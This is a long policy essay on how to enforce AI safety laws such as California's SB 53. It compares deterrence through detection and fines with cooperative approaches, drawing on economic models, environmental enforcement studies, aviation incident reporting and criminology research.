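The gain also grows when labs race. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. The same month, the company released Opus 5.5 to compete with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Almazora noted. By then it had also committed at least $518 billion to computing, and it must pay about 80% of that however much computing it uses. A company with such commitments has to keep paying while a safety assessment delays the product that would earn the money back.

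In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modeled such a race mathematically. Two companies compete to be first with a valuable new AI system. Each can take precautions, which cost money and time, or skip them and move $s$ times as fast but risk a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Companies copy strategies that have worked well for others.

Without a regulator, and with a large enough prize, this copying leads both companies to skip precautions over a wide range of risks at which both would gain by taking them. If skipping precautions makes a company $s$ times as fast, the two companies together do better with precautions whenever the risk of disaster exceeds $1 - 1/s$, but they settle on precautions only when it exceeds $1 - 1/(3s)$. For $s = 1.5$, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risks between these thresholds, each company fears losing to a rival that skips precautions.

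A regulator can close this gap by catching reckless companies and slowing them down. With a 50% risk of disaster in the model's payoffs and a regulator that stops every company it catches, a detection rate of just over one third is enough to make taking precautions the better strategy. This result supports the detection-first view only because the model assumes that a company that gets caught loses the race, so its penalty grows with the prize. If the company instead paid a fixed $1 million and carried on at full speed, even perfect detection would hardly change the payoffs. The model also assumes that companies know how good their regulator is before they decide how careful to be, whereas real companies would have to guess.

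Bova and colleagues were mainly interested in how to keep regulators diligent. They studied a proposal in which governments license private firms to regulate AI companies, and they compared two ways of paying those firms. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught undermines itself, because a regulator that deters every company has nobody left to catch and earns nothing. It then stops investing in good tests, and the companies notice. Bova and colleagues found that it works better to pay regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behavior they should have caught. This requires the government to have enough expertise to discover what they missed. Hiring auditors to check logs would pose the same problem, because an auditor who loses nothing by missing a breach has little reason to look hard.

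### Duties on the wrong company

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a low minimum standard of safety and assumes strict penalties for anyone who falls below it. Regulation backfires in this setting when the standard applies only to the company that adapts an AI model for a particular use, and not to the model's developer. The result therefore does not show that small fines make matters worse, as the paper's title might suggest.

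A numerical example shows how a safety rule can make a product less safe. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns $2, which the developer and the adapting company share equally, and each company pays a cost in dollars equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, so the product has a safety of 1 and each company earns 75 cents. If a rule then requires only the adapting company to deliver a safety of 0.9, the developer can add nothing, let the adapting company bring the product up to 0.9, and earn 90 cents. The adapting company still earns 9 cents, so it complies. Safety falls from 1 to 0.9 even though both companies obey the rule.

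Setting standards for both companies fixes this. If the developer must add at least 0.55 and the finished product must reach 1.1, safety rises above its unregulated level and each company earns about 80 cents, more than before. In general, Laufer and colleagues found that well-placed standards can leave both sides better off because each can count on the other's effort.

The model leaves out races between labs and undetected breaches, and it assumes that safer products bring in more revenue, which may not hold for risks to third parties. Still, it reveals a gap in the simple formula, which assumes that a single company commits the breach and bears the penalty. A rule that required only deployers to keep logs, and held only them liable for what the logs showed, could give developers a reason to do less safety work themselves, even if the penalties were large and certain.

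### Fines beyond a company's means, and fines it will gladly pay

Raising small fines can strengthen deterrence, but only up to the amount a company can lose. The economist Steven Shavell set out this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has no financial reason to worry about the part it can't pay for, so it takes too little care.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by half a percentage point. On average, the precaution prevents $5 billion of harm. But a company that can lose at most $150 billion saves an average of only $750 million by taking it, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company doesn't take it.

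This overstates the problem for the largest labs, whose owners also stand to lose the value of their shares. Almazora reported that Anthropic's stock market listing could value it at more than $2 trillion. The problem is more serious for a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, because a claim of a few million dollars may bankrupt it. Shavell's argument applies chiefly to payments for harm that has already happened. A regulator that fines a company for skipping a precaution can set a fine the company can afford, since the fine has to outweigh only the gain from skipping it. But the regulator has to find the breach before anyone gets hurt, so it depends more on detection than a court that hears claims from people already harmed.

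Small fines may also increase the behavior they are meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers started charging parents about $3 for coming more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centers roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centers dropped the fine. Detection was practically certain, because a teacher had to wait with the child. Most likely, parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher before the fine, and felt they were buying extra time once it was introduced.

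Employees make a company's decisions, so a fine could weaken their sense of obligation as it can with parents, even if the company's lawyers already treat every fine as a cost. A manager who argues for finishing an assessment because the company promised to will have a harder time persuading colleagues once they can reply that breaking the promise costs at most $1 million. New York's higher maximum for repeat violations makes a second breach more expensive, but $3 million would still be small compared with a $50 million gain.

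### What exposure costs without a fine

The detection-first side has a good reply: a legal cap limits only the fine. A company that gets caught may also lose customers, face lawsuits like the one California brought against OpenAI, or have to withdraw a product. Write $R$ for what exposure costs the company apart from the fine. If it suffers this loss whenever someone finds the breach, whether or not a regulator acts, it complies when

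$$d\,(R + sF) > g.$$

If the $50 million breach has a 90% chance of being discovered, and discovery brings a 30% chance of a $1 million fine, the breach stops being profitable once $R$ passes about $55 million. That is less than 0.1% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Profit would fall by less than revenue, so the company might have to lose more business than that, perhaps 0.5% if its adjusted operating margin of 15% is the right guide to how much profit it would lose. Either way, a modest reaction from customers would deter the breach, which SB 53's fine can't do, and better detection would then be very useful.

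An AI company could lose substantial revenue if customers left or a regulator restricted its model. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest clients could leave because they have no long-term contracts, Almazora reported. Losing those two would have reduced revenue by more than $1 billion at the 2025 level. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to Stan. If Europe supplied a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, a one-month ban would cost over $500 million at the third-quarter rate. A ban also resembles the penalty in Bova and colleagues' model more than a fine does, because it takes away the time the company gained by cutting corners.

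Governments and customers sometimes punish companies for reasons other than carelessness, though. In June 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's ability to shut the company down as a problem for its share offering. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic until a federal judge blocked the move in August, but Almazora traces that dispute to a clash with the White House over how the company's tools are used. Losing a customer in such a dispute gives a company no reason to take more safety precautions and might give it a reason to take fewer.

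Researchers have measured the cost of exposure in other industries, mostly from falls in share prices. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), found that American companies accused of pollution lost market value about equal to their legal penalties, so customers and investors apparently added little punishment of their own. For accounting fraud, by contrast, Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) that damaged reputation cost companies more than seven times as much as all their legal penalties combined.

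*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, 2017) helps explain the contrast. It found that British financial firms suffered reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine when they had wronged their customers or investors, but no such losses when the victims were outsiders. People stop dealing with a company that has cheated them, but seem much less concerned when it has harmed someone else.

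If AI companies' customers behave the same way, $R$ will be large for some breaches and close to zero for others. A bank that paid for a monitored system has a reason to leave if it learns that the monitor was off. Skipping an assessment of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is more like pollution, because it mainly endangers people who aren't the company's customers. The safety laws mainly target this second kind of risk, where the market is least likely to make up for a small fine. Investors could still react if the company had told them it did the assessment.

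Customers and investors also have to hear about the breach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and requires the state's annual summary of them to be anonymous and aggregated. A log that only a regulator may read could therefore raise the chance of discovery without driving away any customers, unless the regulator goes to court or publishes what it found.

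## The case for cooperation first

If companies obeyed only when $pF > g$, American factories would probably break pollution rules much more often than they do. Penalties are limited, yet most firms seem to comply, which Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe as a puzzle of "excessive" compliance. People who put cooperation first don't find this very puzzling, because they doubt that firms comply mainly out of fear of fines.

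*General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan 2005) gives several other reasons why companies comply. Compliance staff are often engineers or safety specialists with a professional sense of duty. Companies also want to keep their "social license", the acceptance of neighbors, journalists, customers and local politicians. Even so, around 2003, about a quarter of the 6,600 American facilities with the largest discharges were in significant breach of the rules. In a survey, environmental lawyers named the number, complexity and constant change of the rules as the chief cause of violations, far ahead of the cost of complying.

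A larger fine does little about a breach that nobody in the company knows about. If an engineer at an AI lab switches off a monitor to clear a backlog and forgets to switch it back on, the lab needs to notice, and a log may help it do so even if no regulator reads it.

### Persuade first, then escalate

The best-known plan for regulating such companies comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). When an inspector finds a problem, they start by explaining the rule and how to meet it. If the company fixes the problem, the matter ends. If it doesn't, the agency sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally takes away its licence. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because the agency should need each higher step less often.

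The agency follows a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* (Gezelius, 2019) describes how inspectors start at the bottom of the pyramid and stay gentle as long as the company shows willingness to comply. They escalate when it resists, and Ayres and Braithwaite want them to come back down when it improves. Starting gently avoids antagonizing companies that would have complied anyway, while the higher steps stop others from exploiting the gentleness. Severe penalties are therefore essential, since agencies, as Ayres and Braithwaite put it, can "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks".

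They also propose "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the company fails to. California and New York have adopted about half of this. Labs write their own safety frameworks and the state can sue a lab that ignores its own, but no public body has to approve the frameworks first, so a lab can comply with one that commits it to little.

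Many regulators have adopted responsive regulation, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), which introduces a review by Jeroen van der Heijden, says it is still not known whether the approach outperforms others on average, or when it works best. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) cites a meta-analysis in which mixtures of interventions did better than single ones, but this doesn't establish which mixture to use.

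A gentle start might work because people who think an authority is entitled to make rules feel a duty to obey it. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) argues that this sense of legitimacy influences compliance more than the fear of punishment does. Legitimacy depends largely on fair procedure, which means that the authority hears people's side, applies rules consistently, explains its decisions and treats people with respect. Most of Tyler's evidence concerns individuals dealing with police and courts, so it applies to companies only through the employees who make their decisions.

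Tyler grants that deterrence reduces offending, but he cites the day-care study as a sign that threats can weaken people's own reasons to comply. Fair enforcement may avoid this. In one experiment, police trained in fair treatment heavily patrolled high-crime areas, and crime fell and the police gained legitimacy. A regulator checking logs could do something similar by publishing how it draws its random samples and hearing the company's explanation for any mismatch before deciding what to do.

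### How companies react when others are fined

Thornton and colleagues tested whether penalties work by frightening other companies. They chose eight cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicized in the second half of 2000. In one, a Kentucky chemical plant paid an $850,000 penalty after an acid leak formed a cloud that forced a thousand residents to leave. They then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at other facilities in the same industries and areas, and 233 took part.

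Deterrence theory assumes that these officials would have heard of the case, raised their estimate of the risk and tightened their own procedures. Only 42% recognized the case in their industry, although 89% could remember some company being fined. Most of those who estimated the fine guessed about a tenth of the actual amount. Yet 63% said that hearing of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most of that 63% had reviewed their environmental programs, and about a third of all the firms had bought new equipment.

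The risk of punishment doesn't seem to explain these reactions. Officials who thought the chance of detection and a fine was high were no more likely to have acted than those who thought it was low. Those who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted, so Thornton and colleagues suggest that news of a penalty mostly reminds well-meaning firms to check their own procedures, and also reassures them that rivals don't get away with cheating. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of people would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would go along as long as the 5% got caught.

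This evidence is weaker for AI than it seems. Officials reported how much risk they saw at the time of the survey, but they could have taken the actions they reported at any earlier time, so some may have acted when they were more afraid. American environmental enforcement was also more than 25 years old by then, and the median respondent put the chance that a serious violation would be discovered at 70%. The survey therefore can't show how companies behave when they expect nobody to look. An AI lab testing a model on its own computers may be closer to that situation.

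Other evidence suggests that regular inspection matters more than news of fines. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005), which drew on interviews with managers of chemical and electroplating plants, found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any particular penalty. Deterrence also mattered much more to small and medium-sized firms than to large ones. In a survey by Oregon's environmental regulator (DEQ) covering a three-year period, 38% of companies had made changes after hearing about inspections, and 14% after hearing about penalties on other firms. Nearly as many, 33%, had made changes after hearing about the agency's technical help as after hearing about inspections.

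### When a company's own monitoring counts against it

Threats can also discourage a company from finding out what its staff are doing. A Delaware official quoted in *Competing Visions* (Rechtschaffen 2000) complained that businesses feared environmental agencies and withheld critical information from them. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) explains the underlying problem. A company that monitors its employees prevents some breaches, but it also produces evidence of the ones it doesn't prevent. If it is liable for every breach, monitoring may cost it more in fines than it saves.

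A company's good records can be used as evidence against it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes how American authorities obtained evidence against the trading firm Princeton Newport from the firm's own documents and its recordings of traders' telephone calls.

Their numerical example needs only a few dollar figures to complete it. Without monitoring, five employees break the rules and the authorities find each breach with a probability of one in five, so the company expects one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the rules, but the probability rises to one in two and the company expects one and a half fines. Suppose each breach does $1 million of harm and monitoring costs $200,000. Monitoring then prevents $2 million of harm for a tenth of that amount, but a company facing a flat fine won't do it:

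| Fine for each breach found | Company's expected cost without monitoring | Company's expected cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | $3.2 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $7.7 million |
| $5 million, reduced to $2 million if the company monitors and reports | $5 million | $3.2 million |

Raising the flat fine from $2 million to $5 million makes monitoring even less attractive, so the usual consequences-first remedy backfires here. But this result depends on the numbers. If monitoring reduced the breaches from five to one, the company would expect only half a fine and would monitor with either fine.

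### Lower penalties for companies that look

The last row of the table shows Arlen and Kraakman's remedy. The company remains liable for every breach, but it pays much less if it has monitored properly, investigated what it found and reported it. They calculate each fine by dividing the harm from a breach by the probability of detection. Without monitoring, the fine is $1 million divided by one-fifth, or $5 million. With monitoring, it is $1 million divided by one-half, or $2 million. In either case, the company's expected fines equal the harm its employees do, so it gains from reducing that harm.

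Arlen and Kraakman argue that the reduced fine should remain substantial. If a company could escape all liability by monitoring, it would have less reason to remove the causes of misconduct, such as bonuses for short-term profit. In *Countering Capture* (2022), Arlen still argues that deterring misconduct requires holding companies liable for it.

When the company finds a breach, it must decide whether to report it. Reporting costs $2 million, while staying silent costs $5 million if the authorities find out, so silence is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 40%. A verifiable log could push the chance above that level, because the company can't quietly delete the entries that revealed the breach. Detection and cooperation support each other in this case, because a higher chance of detection makes reporting the cheaper choice.

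A court could also use the log to check whether the company had monitored at all. Arlen and Kraakman point out that employees often can't tell whether anyone reviews the recordings of their calls, so a firm may announce monitoring and save money by not doing it. If the court can examine the records afterwards, it can deny such a firm the reduced fine.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) solves a simpler problem, in which offenders already know they have broken the rule. The authority lets them report themselves and pay a penalty equal to, or slightly below, what they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. In the earlier example of the skipped assessment, a $10 million fine with a 15% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $1.5 million, so a company would report itself if the penalty for doing so were $1.4 million. Breaking the rule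 costs nearly as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes, and the regulator saves the cost of an investigation.

A generous discount for self-reporting would undo this. If a company could report itself and pay $500,000, it would profit from any breach worth more than that. Once better logs raise the chance of a penalty to 27%, the regulator can charge almost $2.7 million for a self-reported breach.

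California's law leaves little room for such bargains. A lab with a 15% chance of paying the maximum fine of $1 million would report itself only if doing so cut the fine to $150,000 or less, but the penalty clause sets no discount for self-reporting. The law also starts the 15-day reporting period when a lab discovers an incident, so a lab that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, which amounts to a duty to monitor, but each lab largely defines that duty for itself.

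### Protected reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach some weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a system for reporting mistakes and near misses, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. NASA is easier to trust because it has no power to suspend a pilot's licence. Its analysts remove names from the reports and look for hazards that other crews should know about. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the violation involved no accident or crime and the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. Arlen and Kraakman doubted that a promise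 by the authorities to ignore what they learned would persuade companies to report misconduct. NASA's role reduces this problem by keeping the reports away from the enforcer.

Flight-data programs resemble an AI log more closely. Aircraft recorders store measurements such as speed, altitude and engine settings, and software flags events such as an approach that was too fast. Analysts look for patterns across many flights. At many American airlines, only a designated gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can link a flagged flight to its crew. A 2001 federal rule bars the FAA from using data from approved programs to punish airlines or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

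Protecting people who report incidents increases reporting. In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The number of these incidents presumably didn't triple in a year, so controllers must previously have left many of them unreported.

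The effect on accidents is harder to establish. According to the FAA, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. New aircraft and regulations contributed, and nobody can say how much of the fall came from protected data. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2009 that the FAA was not getting the full benefit of a related program, in which airline employees report errors to a committee of the airline, the union and the FAA. The FAA had done little to analyze the reports nationally, and unclear rules allowed some people to treat the program as an amnesty. Trust can also break down, as it did at American Airlines, where the pilots' program lapsed in 2008 in a dispute over discipline.

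### What staff at a lab would write down

Suppose the engineer who forgot to restart the monitor discovers her mistake the next morning. If she expects her colleagues to learn from it, she may write that she switched the monitor off to clear a backlog, that nobody had told her how to restart it, and that the same thing happened in March. If she expects a prosecutor to read the entry, she may write "monitor unavailable, 02:10 to 08:15" and ask a lawyer before adding anything. A commitment protects both entries against later changes, but only the longer one would help the lab prevent another failure.

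Ziosi and her co-authors at Carnegie describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, which it can do only if companies report candidly. But the state could also use those reports to build a case against the companies. The reports go to California's emergency services office rather than to the attorney general, who brings the lawsuits, but the law gives companies no immunity comparable to what pilots receive.

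As a compromise, the regulator could use the automatic record of when the monitor was off as evidence, but not use the engineer's explanation against her or the lab unless she had acted deliberately or lied. The lab then couldn't escape responsibility for a breach by confessing to it, and its staff would still have a reason to explain what went wrong. But they might worry that an honest explanation would show investigators where to look in the automatic record. Pilots also have a stronger incentive to report hazards, because a pilot who conceals one may die in the resulting crash. No rule can reproduce that incentive for a lab's engineers, who rarely face such a direct personal risk.

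### Cooperation under competitive pressure

People who favor deterrence can accept much of this and still doubt that goodwill will last. In one of Thornton and colleagues' eight cases, the vice-president of a Denver electroplating company received a 12-month sentence after letting toxic metals flow into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. Rechtschaffen reviewed the wider record and found relatively little evidence about programs that help companies comply, and more evidence that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions.

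Threats may partly explain even "excessive" compliance. The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that a regulator with limited fines can obtain more compliance by watching past offenders more closely. A company may comply even when a single fine would cost less than compliance, because it wants to get off the list of offenders. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's escalation, and it also requires detection.

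Under SB 53, California can impose only small fines and has no licence to revoke, so it has little room to escalate when a company doesn't cooperate. The European Commission can escalate to much larger fines and market restrictions, so the same patient approach may win more cooperation from companies in the EU than in California.

A company can also abuse a cooperative program. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. It reported this through a disclosure program that spared airlines fines if they stopped the violation at once. But Southwest flew the planes on more than 1,400 flights before completing the inspections, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. After two FAA inspectors brought the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million penalty, and the airline settled for $7.5 million. Braithwaite warns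 in *Responsive Regulation* that money will capture regulation unless third parties take part in it. For AI, those third parties might include independent evaluators or employees with a protected channel for complaints.

Competition makes unsafe behavior more tempting. In *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) found that social norms and pressures did not sufficiently restrain firms in trucking, an industry with many small firms and thin margins. AI labs are much larger and more visible, so public pressure may restrain them more. But they are also racing each other, and Bowles's theory suggests that labs willing to keep their safety promises will stop keeping them if a rival breaks its promises and never gets caught.

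## Does certainty beat severity when the offender is a company?

Criminologists usually conclude that raising the chance of punishment deters more crime than making the punishment harsher. But most of the evidence concerns robbers, burglars and car thieves, and the results from studies of companies are much less clear. If the finding does apply to companies, a regulator with a limited budget should spend it on better logs and worry less about the size of fines.

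### What the crime studies measured

Nagin's reviews are a standard source for the rule, but he states it more narrowly than many people who rely on it. He finds the evidence for certainty far more convincing and consistent than the evidence for severity, and adds that nearly all the evidence for certainty concerns the probability of being caught. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about $d$, the chance that someone finds the breach, and very little about $s$, the chance that a penalty follows. Entorf, surveying the field, also points out that many studies of "expected" sanctions rely only on the probability of detection.

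The most convincing studies of $d$ use sudden changes in policing that were not caused by the crime rate. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud rose much less. During terrorism alerts in Washington in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the National Mall apparently grew by about half, and crime there fell. In a randomized experiment by Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd, police doubled their patrols, on average, at some of a city's worst trouble spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

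Studies of severity have mostly found small effects or none. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Police arrested them about 20% less often than similar people with one such conviction, but the policy was very expensive. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect, and young people in Florida offended about as much after turning 18, when they became subject to adult courts and penalties. Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns, so adding years to a long sentence does little, while a few days in jail can matter a good deal to someone who otherwise expects no punishment.

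Economists read the evidence in much the same way. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that more police reduce crime, but far less that harsher sanctions do. Their best guess, quoted in Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), is that 10% more police reduces violent crime by about 4% and property crime by about 2%. They can't say how much of the reduction is due to deterrence, because police also reduce crime by locking up people who would have committed more.

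Nagin's account is awkward to use in support of logging because he thinks police deter crime mostly as sentinels, whose visible presence prevents a crime before it happens, rather than as apprehension agents, who catch the offender afterwards. Faster responses to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, better investigation probably doesn't raise the risk of arrest much either, and he finds little strong evidence that catching offenders deters others.

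A regulator who samples logs months later is working like a detective, investigating after the fact. The best evidence that certainty deters therefore gives more support to placing an inspector in the building, or using a monitor that alerts someone within minutes, than to keeping logs for later review. The Danish episode also suggests this, because fraud, the offence most like a corporate breach, depended least on whether police were on the street.

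### Can the two factors be separated?

Mendes and McDonald object that the researchers who found no effect of severity were testing the wrong equation. Many of them estimated something like

$$\text{crime rate} = a - b_1\,p - b_2\,F,$$

in which an extra year in prison has the same effect whether police catch everyone or almost no one. Deterrence theory makes no such prediction. It multiplies the two factors, so severity should matter only as far as punishment is likely.

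Mendes and McDonald sorted 39 analyses from 33 published studies by whether researchers had multiplied the certainty and severity of punishment or added them. Severity reduced crime in 15 of the 24 analyses that multiplied them, and in almost none of those that added them. Mendes and McDonald then reanalyzed figures for about thirty American states in 1970. A robbery carried an expected 1.8 months in prison, a burglary about six days and a larceny about three days. States where the expected time was longer had less of all three crimes.

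Their logic is sound, but this result can't show that severity matters by itself. Expected time in prison is short in states that rarely catch anyone, so it would predict crime even if offenders cared only about being caught. A better test takes logarithms. Since $\ln(pF) = \ln p + \ln F$, a model can give the two factors separate weights, which should be equal if offenders care only about the expected penalty. When Mendes and McDonald ran such a model, longer sentences reduced robbery and burglary but had no effect on larceny. Even this model compares states with one another, and Nagin distrusts such comparisons because crime rates can affect punishment as well as the reverse.

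The two sides are closer than they seem. Nagin accepts that detection must lead to something unpleasant, and he doubts only the value of lengthening prison sentences that are already long. The fines in the Californian and New York laws are low, and his reading of the evidence readily allows for severity to matter at that level.

Companies may also care more about severity than robbers do. One common explanation for the weak effect of long sentences is that offenders are impatient, so seven years in prison seems hardly worse to them than five. A fine is paid all at once, so doubling it doubles the loss. Another explanation is that people overestimate small risks, which makes them overreact when a very low chance of arrest rises slightly. A company with a legal department may be less prone to this, although it still has to guess its chance of being caught.

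### Eighty results on corporate offending

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies to compare how laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and mixtures of these affect corporate offending. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did not do so in every type of study. Mixtures consistently reduced offending by both companies and the individuals within them.

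Comparing regulatory policy with punitive sanctions does not cleanly separate certainty from severity. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and broader review by much the same team, defines regulatory policy as the routine work that makes discovery more likely, such as inspections, and measures it partly by an agency's budget and staff. This category is mostly $d$. Punitive sanctions include fines and jail sentences but also the likelihood of prosecution, so that category combines $F$ with $s$.

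"Multiple treatments" is the more misleading label. The reviewers used it when they couldn't separate the measures that a study had combined into one number. One of their examples is a survey score that adds together managers' ratings of how likely prosecution and inspection are. A strong result for such scores may only show that several questions measure a manager's fear of enforcement more reliably than one question does, so it doesn't show that a regulator who uses several tools will do better than one who uses a single tool well.

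The 2014 review gives averages for companies observed at a single point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending. Correlations and differences use different scales, so a value of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing for both.

| Measure | Type of effect | Results pooled | Average | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | difference between groups | 5 | 0.02 | marginally |
| Punitive sanctions | difference between groups | 5 | 0.20 | no |
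| Punitive sanctions | correlation | 10 | 0.08 | no |
| Regulatory policy | difference between groups | 8 | 0.87 | yes |
| Regulatory policy | correlation | 18 | −0.06 | no |
| Multiple treatments | correlation | 6 | 0.11 | yes |

Regulatory policy has the largest effect in the table and the only negative one. Simpson and colleagues suggest, as conjecture, that beyond some point more regulation may provoke defiance. The negative result seems at least as likely to come from agencies inspecting their worst companies most often, which makes inspections look useless or harmful in a simple correlation. The only consistent effect, for multiple treatments, is small. Its correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending.

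The reviewers warn against relying on any of these results. Most of their averages are based on fewer than ten studies. Studies tended to find stronger deterrence if they were older, had weaker designs, or asked people about their own conduct. The reviewers write in their summary that no effect of regulatory policy on companies was significant, but the 0.87 in their results was. The research organization 3ie, which grades how trustworthy reviews are, has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues, whose result is better known.

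Pooling such different studies may simply hide more than it reveals. Single industries with good records are more informative.

### One fine and many paper mills

Water pollution is the best-studied case, because American plants have to report their own discharges every month. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and concluded that inspections and penalties reduce later violations, both at the plants that receive them and at others. They also reduce emissions, which is the purpose of the rules. Alm and Shimshack (2014) agree in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* that enforcement deters, but think deterrence can't explain everything companies do.

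*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) is the study most relevant to logs. It followed 217 large pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities from 1988 to 1996. After an authority fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds the following year, and the other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations far less than an additional fine.

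This result fits the certainty rule if the two steps are kept separate, despite seeming to contradict it. Regulators already knew about most violations because the mills had reported them, so $d$ was near its maximum and an inspection could add little to it. A fine, however, showed every mill in the state that the authority was prepared to act on what it knew, which changed the mills' beliefs about $s$.

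The mills' record also creates a problem for the consequences-first view. Over nine years they committed 423 violations and received 24 fines averaging $48,000, which works out to one fine for about every 18 violations and an expected penalty of about $2,700 per violation. A company that considered only whether $pF > g$ would have had little to fear from fines, yet in an average month only about 2% of the plants were in violation. Either the mills gained almost nothing by breaking the limits, or they had other reasons to comply. One fine of this size also apparently changed the conduct of a whole state's industry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies ignore small penalties.

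This estimate calls for some caution because it depends on a few places: only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any such fines. A typical state had about nine of these mills and two violations a year, so a two-thirds drop means one or two fewer violations a year. An authority that started fining mills may also have begun pressing all its mills in other ways. The officials whom Thornton and colleagues surveyed often couldn't identify a major case in their own industry, which makes such a strong reaction to a neighbor's fine a little surprising.

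All of this also depends on the monthly reports being honest. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported higher discharges when an inspector was present, which would suggest that they underreported at other times, and found no significant difference. One likely reason is that an employee who deliberately falsifies a report can go to jail. Self-reporting can work much worse where lying carries no risk. In Gujarat, for example, pollution auditors paid by the plants they audited routinely understated emissions. SB 53 prohibits certain false statements, but its civil penalties fall on the developer, not on the person who wrote the statement.

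If verifiable logs worked perfectly, an AI regulator would know about most breaches, roughly as the American water authorities already did. How useful that knowledge was would then depend on what the regulator did about the breaches.

### When a weak threat makes things worse

Shimshack and Ward's inspections and fines are rough stand-ins for certainty and severity. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2014) tried to measure both properly, using data on 508 large American chemical plants from 1995 to 2001. They measured certainty by how often federal regulators had penalized a plant, or similar plants in the same state, over the previous year, and severity by the average cost per penalty. They measured conduct by dividing the amount of suspended solids in a plant's wastewater by the amount its permit allowed.

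Where penalties were already both likely and large, raising either their likelihood or their size reduced pollution, and raising the likelihood worked better. This matches the criminologists' rule that certainty deters more than severity, and certainty here includes the chance that detection leads to a penalty. Where enforcement was weak, raising either one was associated with *more* pollution, and likelihood had the larger harmful effect.

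Their explanation adds one term to the basic condition. Suppose a manager gets some satisfaction from obeying the law, worth $w$, and that threats erode it. The company then complies when

$$pF + w(p, F) > g.$$

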